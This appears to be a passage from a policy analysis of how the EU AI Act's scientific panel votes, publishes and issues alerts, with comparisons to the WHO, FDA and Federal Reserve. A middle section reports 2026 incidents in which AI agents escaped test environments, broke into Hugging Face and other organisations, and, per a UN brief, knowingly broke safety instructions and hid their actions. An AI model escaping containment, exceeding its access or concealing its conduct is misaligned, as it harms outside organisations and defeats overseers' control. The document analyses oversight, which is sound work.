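With 60 members and a correlation of 0.3, this gives 60 / 18.7, or about 3.2 independent members. Doubling the panel to 120 would raise the figure only to 3.3, while keeping 60 members and reducing the correlation to 0.1 would raise it to 8.7. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured the correlation for the EU panel.

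One new test by someone using a different method could be more useful than another 20 votes. The panel could also ask small groups to examine different evidence before they compare conclusions, so one bad benchmark does not mislead them all.

Similar information may also affect the best voting threshold. *Similarity of Information and Collective Action* (2024) models a monetary policy committee whose members face public hostility if they vote to raise interest rates. It examines how the similarity of members' information affects their willingness to vote for an increase and the best threshold for passing one. EU panel members could face similar pressure, since a company might stop cooperating with researchers who voted for an alert about its model. The right threshold for such a panel depends on this pressure and on how similar the members' information is, as well as on the number of seats.

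### Should fewer votes be enough?

A third of the members can already authorise a request for a company's documents. One could argue that the same share, 20 votes, should be enough for an alert, since an alert is only a warning. If 20 experts suspect that a model could help someone make a pathogen, the office would surely want to know, even if the other 40 disagree or know little about biology.

The Commission chose a majority threshold because alerts could harm providers. A lower threshold would also make it easier for members with the same outlook, or the same former employer, to issue alerts that most of their colleagues thought weak. The AI Office might then treat alerts as the opinions of a faction.

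The wording of the question may matter more than the threshold. A member who puts the probability of danger at 14% will vote no if the chair asks whether a model is dangerous, but may well vote yes if the chair asks whether there is reason to suspect a danger. With the right question, a well-founded alert should usually be able to get 31 votes, provided that enough members can vote. Fixing the recusal rule therefore seems more urgent than lowering the threshold for everyone.

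Another proposal would let a small subgroup issue urgent alerts. Seven members on call could meet within hours of a model's release, while collecting 31 votes might take a week. Speed would matter most for models with published weights.

The current rules almost certainly forbid a subgroup from issuing an alert on its own, since Article 18 requires a majority of the whole panel. Allowing it would also give a few people, perhaps chosen with the secretariat's help, the power to accuse a company in the panel's name. A subgroup of seven might not include anyone who understood the danger in question.

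The panel can gain most of this speed without a change in the law. A subgroup could examine the evidence and draft the alert in two days, and the whole panel could then vote online. Article 11 requires members to work within the deadlines in the rules of procedure, so those rules could set a 48-hour limit for urgent votes. If only 40 members replied in time, the alert would need support from 78% of them, which is a good reason to keep the draft short and limited to claims the evidence clearly supports. The panel could add to the alert later.

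### Minority opinions

The Regulation does not say whether members who lose a vote can attach their own opinion to an alert. Allowing this would help the AI Office. If 35 members supported an alert and five of the others thought the main test was flawed, officials could read the objection and know straight away what to check.

The main objection to including a dissent in the alert is that a company's lawyers would quote it in any later dispute. They might, but the dissent would not undermine a decision based on evidence the AI Office had checked for itself. The disagreement would look worse if the lawyers discovered it later, after the alert had implied that everyone agreed.

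Publishing dissents would show outsiders how strong the case for an alert was and might discourage exaggerated alerts. But members could come under pressure from companies or campaigners, and a dissent might reveal confidential test results. The panel could leave out names and confidential details, and publish a dissent only when the alert became public. A dissent published without the alert would reveal the accusation but give readers only the case against it.

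Members who voted for an alert that did not pass also need a way to record their reasons. With eight recusals, a draft could get 30 votes for and 22 against and still fail. The panel should keep a written record of the arguments on both sides, so that the drafters do not have to start again if new evidence appears a month later.

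## Deliberating in public or in confidence

A panel can choose separately how open to be about its members' names, the evidence they read, their discussion and their conclusion. The EU panel's rules are unclear about whether an alert ever has to become public, though they are clearer on other points. The panel's dissenting opinions can safely become public only when the alert does.

| | EU scientific panel | WHO Emergency Committee | FDA advisory committee |
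|---|---|---|---|
| **Names** | Public, with declarations of interests | Public, but secret in 2009 | Public |
| **Evidence** | No general duty to publish it | Summary in the WHO's statement | Public before the meeting, without trade secrets |
| **Discussion** | Private, with short reports of the topics | Private, with a summary of the committee's views | Public, except for closed sessions |
| **Conclusion** | Opinions and recommendations public, with exceptions; alerts unclear | Public | Public, with each member's vote |

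### What Articles 12 and 13 require

Article 12 of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation requires the panel to work "in a transparent manner". The secretariat must publish members' names, CVs and declarations, the rules of procedure, the panel's opinions and recommendations, and the participants and conclusions of hearings. The list does not include minutes, votes or alerts.

Opinions and recommendations are exempt from publication if publishing them would disclose confidential business information, trade secrets or "strategic interests of the Union". The Regulation does not define strategic interests. They could reasonably include a weakness in the software that runs power stations, but officials might also try to use the phrase to withhold an opinion that would be awkward during trade talks with the United States.

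The European Commission's 2025 call for applicants sets a narrower test, allowing exceptions only where disclosure would undermine an interest protected by Article 4 of the EU's access-to-documents law, Regulation 1049/2001. Those interests include public security, international relations and companies' commercial interests, but not the Commission's reputation. A court would give the Implementing Regulation more weight than the call, but panel members could fairly hold the Commission to what it told them when they applied.

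Article 13 forbids members to disclose confidential information they acquire through panel work, and they can lose their place if they do. The EU treaties' duty of professional secrecy still binds them after they leave. So officials decide what to publish, and if they publish too little, members cannot release confidential documents to make up for it.

Members can presumably still publish research they did before the panel took up a subject. It is less clear whether they could mention that the panel was drafting an alert about a model covered in that research. The rules of procedure have to cover how Articles 12 and 13 apply, so they would be a good place to settle this.

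The European Commission has published short summaries of the panel's meetings. Its web page on the panel lists only the topics of a special meeting on 9 October 2026: loss-of-control incidents, how easily people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself. Its account of the November meeting also named OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies that had received questions. Neither account mentions disagreement among members.

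### Does anyone have to publish an alert?

Article 12 can reasonably be read as covering alerts. It applies to opinions and recommendations that the panel gives as part of its tasks under Article 68(3) of the AI Act, and alerting the AI Office is one of those tasks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. An alert is also much like an opinion because it contains the panel's reasoned view of a model.

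The argument against a duty to publish alerts is somewhat better. The 2025 call twice lists opinions, recommendations and qualified alerts separately. The Regulation also requires a secure interface for sending alerts, which would be odd if they had to go on a website "without undue delay". The Commission did not adopt the Future of Life Institute's proposal to publish alerts without naming the model or provider.

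The secretariat therefore probably does not have to publish an alert, but Article 12 does not forbid it from doing so as long as it removes confidential information.

### Asking for an alert

EU citizens and residents can ask the Commission for documents it holds, including documents it received from others. The Commission normally has 15 working days to reply. If it refuses, the person can ask it to reconsider and then go to the EU courts or the European Ombudsman.

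A journalist could ask for every qualified alert the AI Office had received since August 2026, without knowing that any particular alert existed. Even a refusal would probably reveal whether there were any.

The Commission could refuse to release an alert if disclosure would harm an investigation or a company's commercial interests, unless there was an overriding public interest in disclosure. Requesters have had little success arguing that such an interest exists, and Wyatt critically examines the Court of Justice's interpretation of it in *The Anaemic Existence of the Overriding Public Interest in Disclosure*. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would harm public security, regardless of the public interest. In either case, it should still release any parts of the document that no exception covers.

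The Commission can skip this analysis for some types of file and rely on a "general presumption" that disclosure would be harmful. The closest precedent for alerts is *Sea Handling v Commission* (2016). A company that handled baggage at Milan's airports had asked for documents from a state aid case, including the complaint that started it, and the Court of Justice upheld the Commission's refusal. An alert resembles such a complaint because both can lead officials to investigate a company.

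The European Commission (2024) set out how it handles requests for access to documents in an annex to its Rules of Procedure. According to Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency*, the annex extends the presumption against disclosure to cases under the Digital Services Act, although no court had approved this. The campaign group also found internal guidance that described refusing access during some kinds of investigation for which the courts had not yet recognised a presumption. The Commission could easily take the same approach to the AI Act. The environmental group ClientEarth challenged the new rules in court in September 2025, according to Agence Europe's *NGO ClientEarth taking European Commission to EU Court of Justice* (2025).

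The European Ombudsman has already rejected the presumption in a related case. In September 2023, a journalist asked the Commission for the report that the Digital Services Act requires from the social media company X on its platform's risks. The Commission refused without assessing the report individually. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found that this was maladministration in her *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2026). She also rejected the Commission's claim that wanting to scrutinise a large platform's compliance was a private interest, and mentioned the speed of AI development as one reason the public needs timely information about risks.

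The decision would be of limited help to someone who wanted to see an alert. Anjinho relied heavily on the rule that platforms must eventually publish their risk reports, and the AI Act has no such rule for alerts. The Commission also did not accept her recommendation. The case took more than two and a half years, by which time most AI models would be obsolete.

A requester would have a better chance after the AI Office had closed an alert without taking measures, because no investigation would need protecting. The courts have also distinguished between discussions and results. The European Ombudsman explains that the confidentiality of the European Central Bank's Governing Council covers its members' deliberations but not their decisions. The bank has its own legal rules, so this is only an analogy, but it would support releasing an alert while keeping the panel's debate about it private.

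### The secret influenza committee of 2009

The WHO's experience in 2009 is the best-known example of the harm that secrecy about a panel can do. In April, a new strain of H1N1 influenza was spreading in Mexico and the United States. Director-General Margaret Chan convened the first Emergency Committee under the current International Health Regulations and declared an international emergency on its advice. In June, after consulting the committee again, she declared the outbreak a pandemic.

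The WHO did not name the committee's members because it wanted to protect them from commercial and political pressure. This was a real concern. Some governments had contracts with vaccine makers that took effect once the WHO declared a pandemic, so a great deal of money depended on the committee's advice.

Because the pandemic was fairly mild, governments were left with vaccines and antiviral drugs they did not need. Critics pointed out that the WHO had removed a reference to "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from a description of pandemics on its website shortly before the announcement. Some suspected that drug companies had influenced the decision but could not check the members' interests because they did not know who the members were.

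In June 2010, Deborah Cohen of the BMJ, a medical journal, and Philip Carter of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that Roche and GlaxoSmithKline, the makers of the main influenza drugs, had paid experts who helped write the WHO's 2004 guidance on pandemic drugs and vaccines. The experts had disclosed such ties in other publications, but the WHO had not published them with its guidance. The same month, a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly criticised the WHO's lack of transparency.

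Chan denied that commercial interests had affected her decisions. The WHO published the committee members' names in August 2010, when it declared the pandemic over. Several had declared links to industry, such as consultancy work or research funding for their institutions.

An international committee led by Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, reviewed the WHO's response and reported in May 2011. It found no evidence that companies had influenced the WHO's decisions or tried to. Chan had appointed the review committee, so it was not fully independent of her, but it questioned officials and critics and had access to internal documents.

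Fineberg's committee accepted that the WHO had meant well by keeping the names secret, but concluded that the secrecy had fed suspicions that the WHO had something to hide. The WHO usually named expert advisers after their meeting, which suited a group that met for a day or two but not a committee that advised on a pandemic for more than a year. The review also criticised the WHO for failing to manage members' potential conflicts of interest promptly, and asked it to adopt more open procedures.

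The WHO changed its practice in July 2013, when it convened an Emergency Committee on the MERS coronavirus and published the members' names at the start. It now also publishes summaries of members' relevant interests and a statement after each meeting. The amended International Health Regulations require the Director-General to tell governments who is on a committee when passing on the committee's views.

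The EU panel has avoided the WHO's original mistake, but the 2009 case also suggests a risk in keeping alerts secret. If a newspaper discovered that the panel had warned about a model months before an accident, readers might suspect the AI Office of protecting the company, even if the office had closed the alert for a good reason. That reason would be much less convincing if published after the accident than before it.

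### How the FDA meets in public

The FDA announces its advisory committee meetings at least 15 days in advance. It normally publishes briefing documents from the company and from FDA reviewers, with trade secrets removed, at least two business days before the meeting. Anyone can watch online and read the transcript later. The FDA normally sets aside at least an hour for the public to speak.

Officials can close part of a meeting to discuss patients' personal information or trade secrets, such as how a company manufactures a vaccine. They must announce the closure beforehand and give a legal reason. The panel can still discuss most of the evidence on a drug's benefits and risks in public because clinical trial results do not reveal how to make the drug.

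Openness lets outsiders check the experts' reasoning. A doctor who disagrees with a vote can see which trial persuaded the committee, and researchers have used the records to study conflicts of interest and whether members copy one another. Researchers could not study the EU panel this way if it published only the topics of its meetings.

Meeting in public also puts pressure on panel members. In April 2016, an FDA committee considered eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease that mainly affects boys. More than 50 members of the public spoke, most of them patients, parents and doctors who wanted the FDA to approve it. Seven of the 13 voting members still said that the main study had not shown that the drug worked, while three said it had and three abstained. It must have been hard to vote no in front of those families, and no one can know whether their presence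 changed any votes.

People who speak at public hearings may not be typical. Abola and Prasad (2016) studied public speakers at meetings of the FDA's cancer drug committee between 2009 and 2014. More than 90% supported the drug, and about 30% reported financial ties to the company, which in some cases had paid for their travel. At a public hearing on an AI model, businesses that had built products on it would have a strong reason to attend, while people it might harm would probably not know to come.

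### What happens when experts know they are on the record

The best evidence on how publicity changes expert discussion comes from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates. Its staff recorded meetings to help them write the minutes, and most members believed the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that the staff had kept transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish old and new transcripts with a five-year delay.

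Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought no outsider would read it with what they said once they knew outsiders would. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) makes this comparison using transcripts from Greenspan's chairmanship, between 1987 and 2006. The researchers sorted members' remarks into topics with a statistical method that finds words that tend to occur together, so they didn't have to read and label each remark.

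Hansen and colleagues compared how newer and more experienced members changed after 1993. Simply comparing the whole committee before and after that year could mislead, because the economy and the committee's other practices changed too. Changes that affected everyone equally would cancel out when comparing the two groups. Publicity should affect newer members more, since their reputations are less settled and they have more to gain from impressing outsiders.

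They looked for two effects that economic theory predicts, and found both. "Discipline" means people prepare better when others will judge their work, and "conformity" means they avoid saying anything that might look foolish. After 1993, newer members covered more topics and used more figures when discussing the state of the economy, but took less part in the back-and-forth when debating interest rates.

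To see which effect mattered more, Hansen and colleagues measured how often other members later took up the topics each member had raised. Newer members became more influential after 1993, which suggests that better preparation outweighed the loss of spontaneity. But the study did not show that the committee set better interest rates.

Other research is less favourable to openness. Meade and Stasavage (2008) found that FOMC members became less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan's proposals after the change. In a laboratory experiment, Fehrler and Hughes (2018) found that groups combined their members' private information less well when outsiders could see who had said what. People who want to look competent may not admit that they are unsure.

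These findings only partly apply to the EU panel. The FOMC is a small group of senior officials who meet about eight times a year under a powerful chair. The EU panel has 60 part-time members, many of them early in their careers, so the effects that Hansen and colleagues found among newer members could be more widespread. The FOMC's transcripts also stay secret for five years, and a live broadcast would probably make people more cautious than a delayed transcript.

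The panel could get much of the discipline of public meetings without broadcasting its own. Before a discussion, members could each write a short assessment of the evidence, knowing that the panel might later publish it anonymously. They could then argue freely in private. Someone who had misread a test could admit it without worrying about how it would look to a future employer.

### What is different about AI

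An alert about a dangerous capability may help someone who wants to misuse the model. If the panel finds questions that get a chatbot to explain how to make a pathogen safer to handle and easier to spread, it has to send them to the AI Office as evidence but should not publish them. The risk of misuse is a good reason to remove the questions from the published alert, but a much weaker reason to hide that the panel found a problem, because attackers learn little from knowing that a popular model has biological risks.

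The effect on share prices is another reason for caution about making alerts public. If a listed company worth $500 billion lost 2% of its value after an alert, its shareholders would lose $10 billion, even if the AI Office later found nothing wrong. But secrecy would not remove this problem, because anyone who knew about the alert could leak the news or trade on it. That would include the panel's 60 members, officials at the AI Office and, if the office took measures, the AI Board's representatives from 27 countries. US stock exchanges often halt trading in a small drug company's shares during an FDA meeting, so that investors learn the result at the same time. The Commission could similarly publish news of an alert when markets are closed.

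Companies may also put pressure on panel members, whose names are public. Unlike the FDA, the EU panel could publish only the vote count and the main arguments on each side, and disclose how each member voted only to a court or the Ombudsman. This would make the panel harder to study, but the AI field is small enough that a company could hold a grudge against members who voted for an alert.

The greatest risk of secrecy is that the AI Office could close an alert without giving reasons. Panel members who complained publicly about this might breach Article 13, and Members of the European Parliament could not ask about an alert they did not know existed.

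### Three ways to publish an alert

| Option | What outsiders learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publish only that an alert exists | That the panel suspects a danger | Nobody can judge how serious it is |
| Publish a redacted summary | The model, the type of danger and what the AI Office did | Takes time to prepare, and the provider may dispute the wording |
| Publish the full alert after a delay | The panel's evidence and reasoning | May come too late for users to protect themselves |

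Publishing only the existence of an alert could be the most unfair option for companies, even though it seems the most cautious. If the Commission named the provider without giving reasons, the provider could not answer the accusation. Customers and investors might suspect every leading AI company if the Commission named no one. Publishing a total every six months would do less harm. The Commission might report, for example, that the AI Office had received three alerts and closed two, so Parliament would at least know there was something to ask about.

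A redacted summary would be more useful. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has shown that a scientific panel can quickly publish a warning about a named company. It released its brief on the Hugging Face break-in as an "advance unedited version" and distinguished what the incident had shown from what might happen with more capable systems. The EU panel may have no confirmed incident, but it could make the same distinction to show that an alert expresses a suspicion.

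Delayed publication is common in computer security. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The deadline gives the company a reason to hurry. If it fixes the flaw in time, the team usually waits another 30 days so that users can install the update.

A 90-day delay before publication would work well for a faulty safeguard on a model that runs on the provider's own servers. It would not work for instructions on making a pathogen, which would be just as dangerous after 90 days, or for a model whose published weights nobody can recall. In those cases the panel should permanently remove the dangerous details and publish the rest.

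The Commission could combine these options. It could publish a redacted summary when the AI Office decides what to do about an alert, or 60 days after the panel sends it, whichever comes first. The 60 days should run from the first version of the alert, because the office can postpone its own deadline by asking for more information. If early publication would endanger people or an investigation, the office could delay it by 30 days at a time, but only after giving the AI Board written reasons. The alert itself, with dangerous details and trade secrets removed, could follow after a year.

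This probably would not require a change in the law, since Article 18 lets the panel add procedures for alerts to its rules. The secretariat would have to agree, but if it refused, the Commission could amend Article 12 to include alerts. It should start with those that the AI Office closes without taking measures, because an alert that leads to a fine or a recall is likely to become public anyway.

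## Acting without a formal alert

As of 6 December 2026, no qualified alert has become public. The scientific panel may have sent one in confidence, but neither the Commission's accounts of the panel's meetings nor press coverage of the AI Office's enforcement mentions one. The panel has still contributed to the EU's response to this year's most serious AI incidents, mainly by helping the AI Office write questions for OpenAI and Anthropic.

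### What members can do without 31 votes

An alert obliges the AI Office to decide within two weeks whether to act. The panel's other options are usually quicker to arrange, but none requires the office to make that decision.

| Option | Why it can be quick | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to the AI Office | One expert can give it in a conversation | Make the office respond |
| Questions for companies | Members can add them to a request the office is already drafting | Make the Commission send them, or give members a right to read the answers |
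| Thematic hearing | The chair can ask for one if three members want it | Compel witnesses to attend |
| Evaluation for the Commission | The Commission can appoint panel members without an open call | Begin without a Commission decision |
| Public warning | A member can publish as soon as the evidence is ready | Oblige anyone to act, or use confidential information |

Giving advice takes the least effort. A biologist on the panel might notice that a provider has dropped a test from its latest system card and mention it to an official the same day. The official could ask the provider about it or do nothing, and nobody outside the AI Office would know which. A written opinion is harder to ignore because the secretariat normally has to publish it, but members need time to agree on the text.

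National authorities can also ask the panel for advice to strengthen their own enforcement, according to the preamble to the Implementing Regulation (Springlex edition). This may be the better route when the danger comes from one company's product, such as a medical chatbot, rather than from the underlying model.

An evaluation has more legal force than an alert, because the Commission can fine a provider that refuses access. But panel members cannot start an evaluation themselves.

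A public warning may be the only useful step when thousands of people are downloading a dangerous model's weights. However, a panel member who issues one speaks only for themselves. The company's lawyers might also argue later that the member had prejudged the model, and use that to challenge any evaluation the member worked on.

### The containment failures of 2026

In July, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems after guessing login details that it treated as within the scope of its test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to report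 a May incident in which its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers.

### From the first requests to the November meeting

The Commission began with informal talks. On 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers took effect, officials said they were discussing the hacking incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

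The first formal requests for information followed in late August. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen announced them in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, without naming the recipients. The requests went to leading developers in general and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. According to Soares, the safety questions were about protection against security threats, independent testing and monitoring after release.

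OpenAI and Anthropic also voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about their incidents. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

The panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October. In her opening remarks, she told members that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that one topic was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape. Three days later, Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported that the Commission was increasing pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic.

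After the special meeting, panel members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission, the office asked each company for a full list of containment failures and their effects on the EU, and asked what it had changed in its risk assessment and its safety and security practices as a result. The question about changes was a good one, because a company can describe an accident accurately and still have done little to prevent another.

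Uuk notes that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission has not said who suggested this question, but the panel had discussed the subject on 9 October.

In mid-November, the panel's chair and vice-chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Nicolas Moës, attended meetings of the Advisory Forum and the AI Board to discuss how the three bodies could work together. This gives the panel another informal channel, since the chair can now raise a general concern with national governments in person, as long as he reveals nothing confidential.

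The panel first met in person on 23 November. AI Office staff spent the morning briefing members on the first enforcement actions, and members spent the afternoon planning their initial work. The Commission's account mentions no discussion of the companies' answers.

By 6 December, the Commission was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc reports that formal investigations could begin as early as December.

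### Would an alert have achieved more?

Once the Commission includes a panel member's question in a formal request, the company risks a fine for a misleading answer, as with any other question in the request. Stan notes that refusing to answer is also punishable. The panel's questions were therefore legally backed by Article 91 without a vote, a rapporteur or the 20 authorisations that a formal panel request needs.

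The drawback is that members have no further control. They have no clear right to read the answers, and the AI Office has no deadline for deciding what to do about them. If officials accepted a weak answer from OpenAI, the members who wrote the question might never know.

An alert in October would probably have made little difference at first. The AI Office would have had to choose a measure within two weeks, and the obvious choice was a request for information, which it was already preparing. But an alert would have put a majority of the panel on record as suspecting a specific danger, which would have made it harder for the Commission to drop the matter quietly.

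The informal route was not especially fast either. The special meeting took place 70 days after officials said they were in talks with the two companies. An alert based on public evidence might take six weeks from the start of work to the AI Office's decision, so if members had started on 31 July, they could have had a decision by 11 September. But the panel was only two months old, it was August, and METR had not yet published its investigation of the break-in. A more experienced panel should be able to meet within days of such an incident.

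The panel can still send an alert if the Commission's assessment takes too long. To judge whether it should, members need to know what the companies said. The AI Office could show the replies to the members who contributed questions, with trade secrets removed if necessary, and tell them by what date it expects to decide on its next step.

### Does the AI Act cover a model in testing?

The panel can send alerts only about general-purpose AI models. The Act's definition, which Springlex reproduces, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that this exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's authority. If they are right, the panel could not have sent an alert about an unreleased model that escaped from a test, and the Commission might not be able to investigate it under the Act.

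Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. Gori describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when a company places something on the market or puts it into service. An unreleased model that breaks into another company's computers does not fit this structure well, because it has affected the outside world without becoming a product.

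The Commission answers that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model". In its view, the lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, the first stage in which the model learns from vast amounts of data, and ends when the provider retires the model. The Commission seems to apply this view to incident reports too, since it treated a report on OpenAI's May escape as compulsory.

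Providers must notify the Commission about some models before training ends, which supports this view. The Commission's guidelines also support it, because they generally treat all versions from the same pre-training run as one model. If one version is already on sale in the EU, the provider would struggle to argue that another is exempt because it is still in testing.

The exemption is a stronger defence for a model that the company never releases. Suppose a company trains an experimental model, loses control of it during a test and then deletes it. The Commission could argue that the company had planned to sell the model, and the company could reply that it was only doing research. Applying the rules to the model would leave the exemption with little meaning, but exempting it would let a company avoid scrutiny by abandoning a model after an accident. The EU courts have not settled the question.

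Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin sees a similar problem with orders to withdraw a model. A provider can say it has fixed the fault or switched to a different model. Pandit thinks regulators should make clear which safeguards they could require, perhaps including limits on a model's internet access until the provider fixes the safety problem. The panel could draft a list of such safeguards without waiting for an alert.

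Gori also raises a defence from another EU law, the Product Liability Directive, which lets a manufacturer argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. An AI company might make the same argument about an escaped agent, so Gori asks whether regulators should look instead at what the company did to prevent the escape. That seems the better test, because few companies would want their models to break into someone else's systems.

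The panel could probably have sent an alert about the summer's incidents despite the exemption, by naming a released model from the same provider and explaining why that model might behave the same way. It needed only a reason to suspect a danger, and the provider could hardly have challenged the alert itself in court. At worst, the AI Office would have closed the alert because it thought the Act did not apply.

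The uncertainty is more serious for the Commission, because OpenAI or Anthropic could challenge a fine or a binding order. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the Commission already has the powers it needs, but says the AI Office lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. More staff would help, but they could not remove the doubt about what the exemption covers, whereas a court ruling or a short amendment could.

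### The UN panel, which has no regulator to alert

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 from more than 2,600 applicants. According to the United Nations, the panel must produce an annual report on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. It can also publish shorter "thematic briefs" when it thinks an issue requires one.

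The UN calls its panel an early-warning system, but the panel cannot set rules, enforce standards or tell governments which policies to adopt. It can, however, publish its findings without anyone else's approval, whereas the EU panel relies on its secretariat to publish its opinions.

On 21 September, the UN panel released a brief on the Hugging Face break-in. In the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio named three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had occurred together that summer in a real system outside the laboratory.

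The panel's immediate conclusion was that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity practices. Its more worrying finding was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. A company can fix a badly isolated test environment fairly quickly, but the second problem needs a different remedy, because better isolation may not contain agents that understand it and look for a way around it.

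The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The panel did not predict that a severe case would happen, but it warned against treating uncertainty as proof of safety. It concluded that methods from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, might not be enough for more capable agents.

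The UN brief came out 18 days before the EU panel's special meeting and explained the incident to the public more fully than the EU panel has so far. But it did not require OpenAI to respond or any official to make a decision. Byline Times later reported that the UN panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

The EU panel can make up for this by using the UN panel's work as evidence. The brief is public, so members could cite it in an alert without asking OpenAI for anything. Bengio sits on both panels and can explain the brief's reasoning, but he cannot share the EU panel's confidential information with the UN.

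### Two weeks to judge an AI-made discovery

A group of cryptographers showed in November that outside experts can sometimes assess a surprising AI result within days. On 16 November, Anthropic gave members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group several mathematical results on lattice cryptography, which hides secrets in high-dimensional grids and is meant to resist quantum computers. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that unreleased Claude models had found the results. The group was newly formed and had 21 experts, according to *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (Newsroom America, 2026).

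The Cryptography Incident Review Group published its findings 14 days later in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The main result was a new quantum attack on certain lattices with a regular algebraic structure. Two US cryptographic standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use such lattices, so a careless reader might have thought both were broken.

The experts explained why they were not. Let n be the size of each structured block in the lattice. If the number of blocks stays fixed, the cost of the attack grows roughly as:

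n^(c × log n)

where c is a constant. With logarithms to base 2, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the exponent of 2 in this cost from 64c to 81c, an increase of about 27%. If the cost grew exponentially with n, that exponent would double. Larger blocks therefore add much less security against the new attack than cryptographers had believed.

However, the two standards keep n at 256 and become stronger by adding more blocks. The formula also can't be used to estimate how many steps an attack would take in practice unless someone works out the constant, c. The group estimated that the real attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even against the smallest versions of the standards, which is far beyond any computer. If c were 1, the formula would give only about 2^64 steps when n is 256.

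The group nevertheless expected researchers to improve the attack soon. It recommended continuing the move to quantum-resistant cryptography, choosing the highest security level each application can support, and combining schemes that rely on different mathematics. It also asked AI companies to report which systems their models had failed to break and how hard they had tried. These reports would be useful because cryptographers trust a system more when skilled attackers have spent a long time failing to break it.

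This review was easier than most of the EU panel's work would be, because Anthropic volunteered the results, the reviewers all knew the field, and they could check a mathematical argument without access to the model that produced it. They also did not need a majority vote or a regulator's permission to publish. They used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate its cost, which probably saved time, but their statement does not name the models or explain how they checked the output.

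The EU panel could copy part of this approach by keeping lists of specialists who are ready to examine particular kinds of claims. For example, a group of five cryptographers could send the AI Office a two-page assessment before the other members had finished reading the evidence. The assessment would have no legal force, but it could help officials decide whether they needed to act that week.

Voluntary review has a serious flaw because the company chooses what to share. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that both companies, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and did not plan to publish their methods. These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results, so the review group's reassurance does not cover them.

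The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Secrecy is sensible while people replace vulnerable systems, but European banks and hospitals use the same internet, and the statement does not mention telling the European Commission. Panel members could suggest that the AI Office ask both companies what their unreleased models can do and who in Europe knows about it. They would not need 31 votes to do so. The companies might reply that models in testing are exempt.

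## How far regulators follow their panels

No alert has been made public yet, so outsiders cannot yet tell how the AI Office treats one. The FDA and the WHO have much longer records, and both usually follow their experts' advice. It is harder to tell how much of this agreement is due to the experts' influence.

### Measuring deference

Deference is the extent to which a regulator follows its panel's advice when it is free not to. It can be measured as the share of recommendations the regulator follows, but this share doesn't show what kind of advice the regulator tends not to follow. If a regulator follows 90% of its panel's advice, the 10% it doesn't follow might all be warnings. Researchers therefore count the cases where the regulator was stricter than its panel separately from those where it was more lenient.

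Some agreement between panels and regulators would also occur by chance. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined the 409 meetings that the FDA's drug committees held from 2010 to 2021. These included 215 votes with a clear result on whether to approve a new drug. The committees voted in favour 149 times, and the FDA approved the drug within a year in 135 of the 215 cases. The votes and decisions matched 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 55% expected if they had been unrelated.

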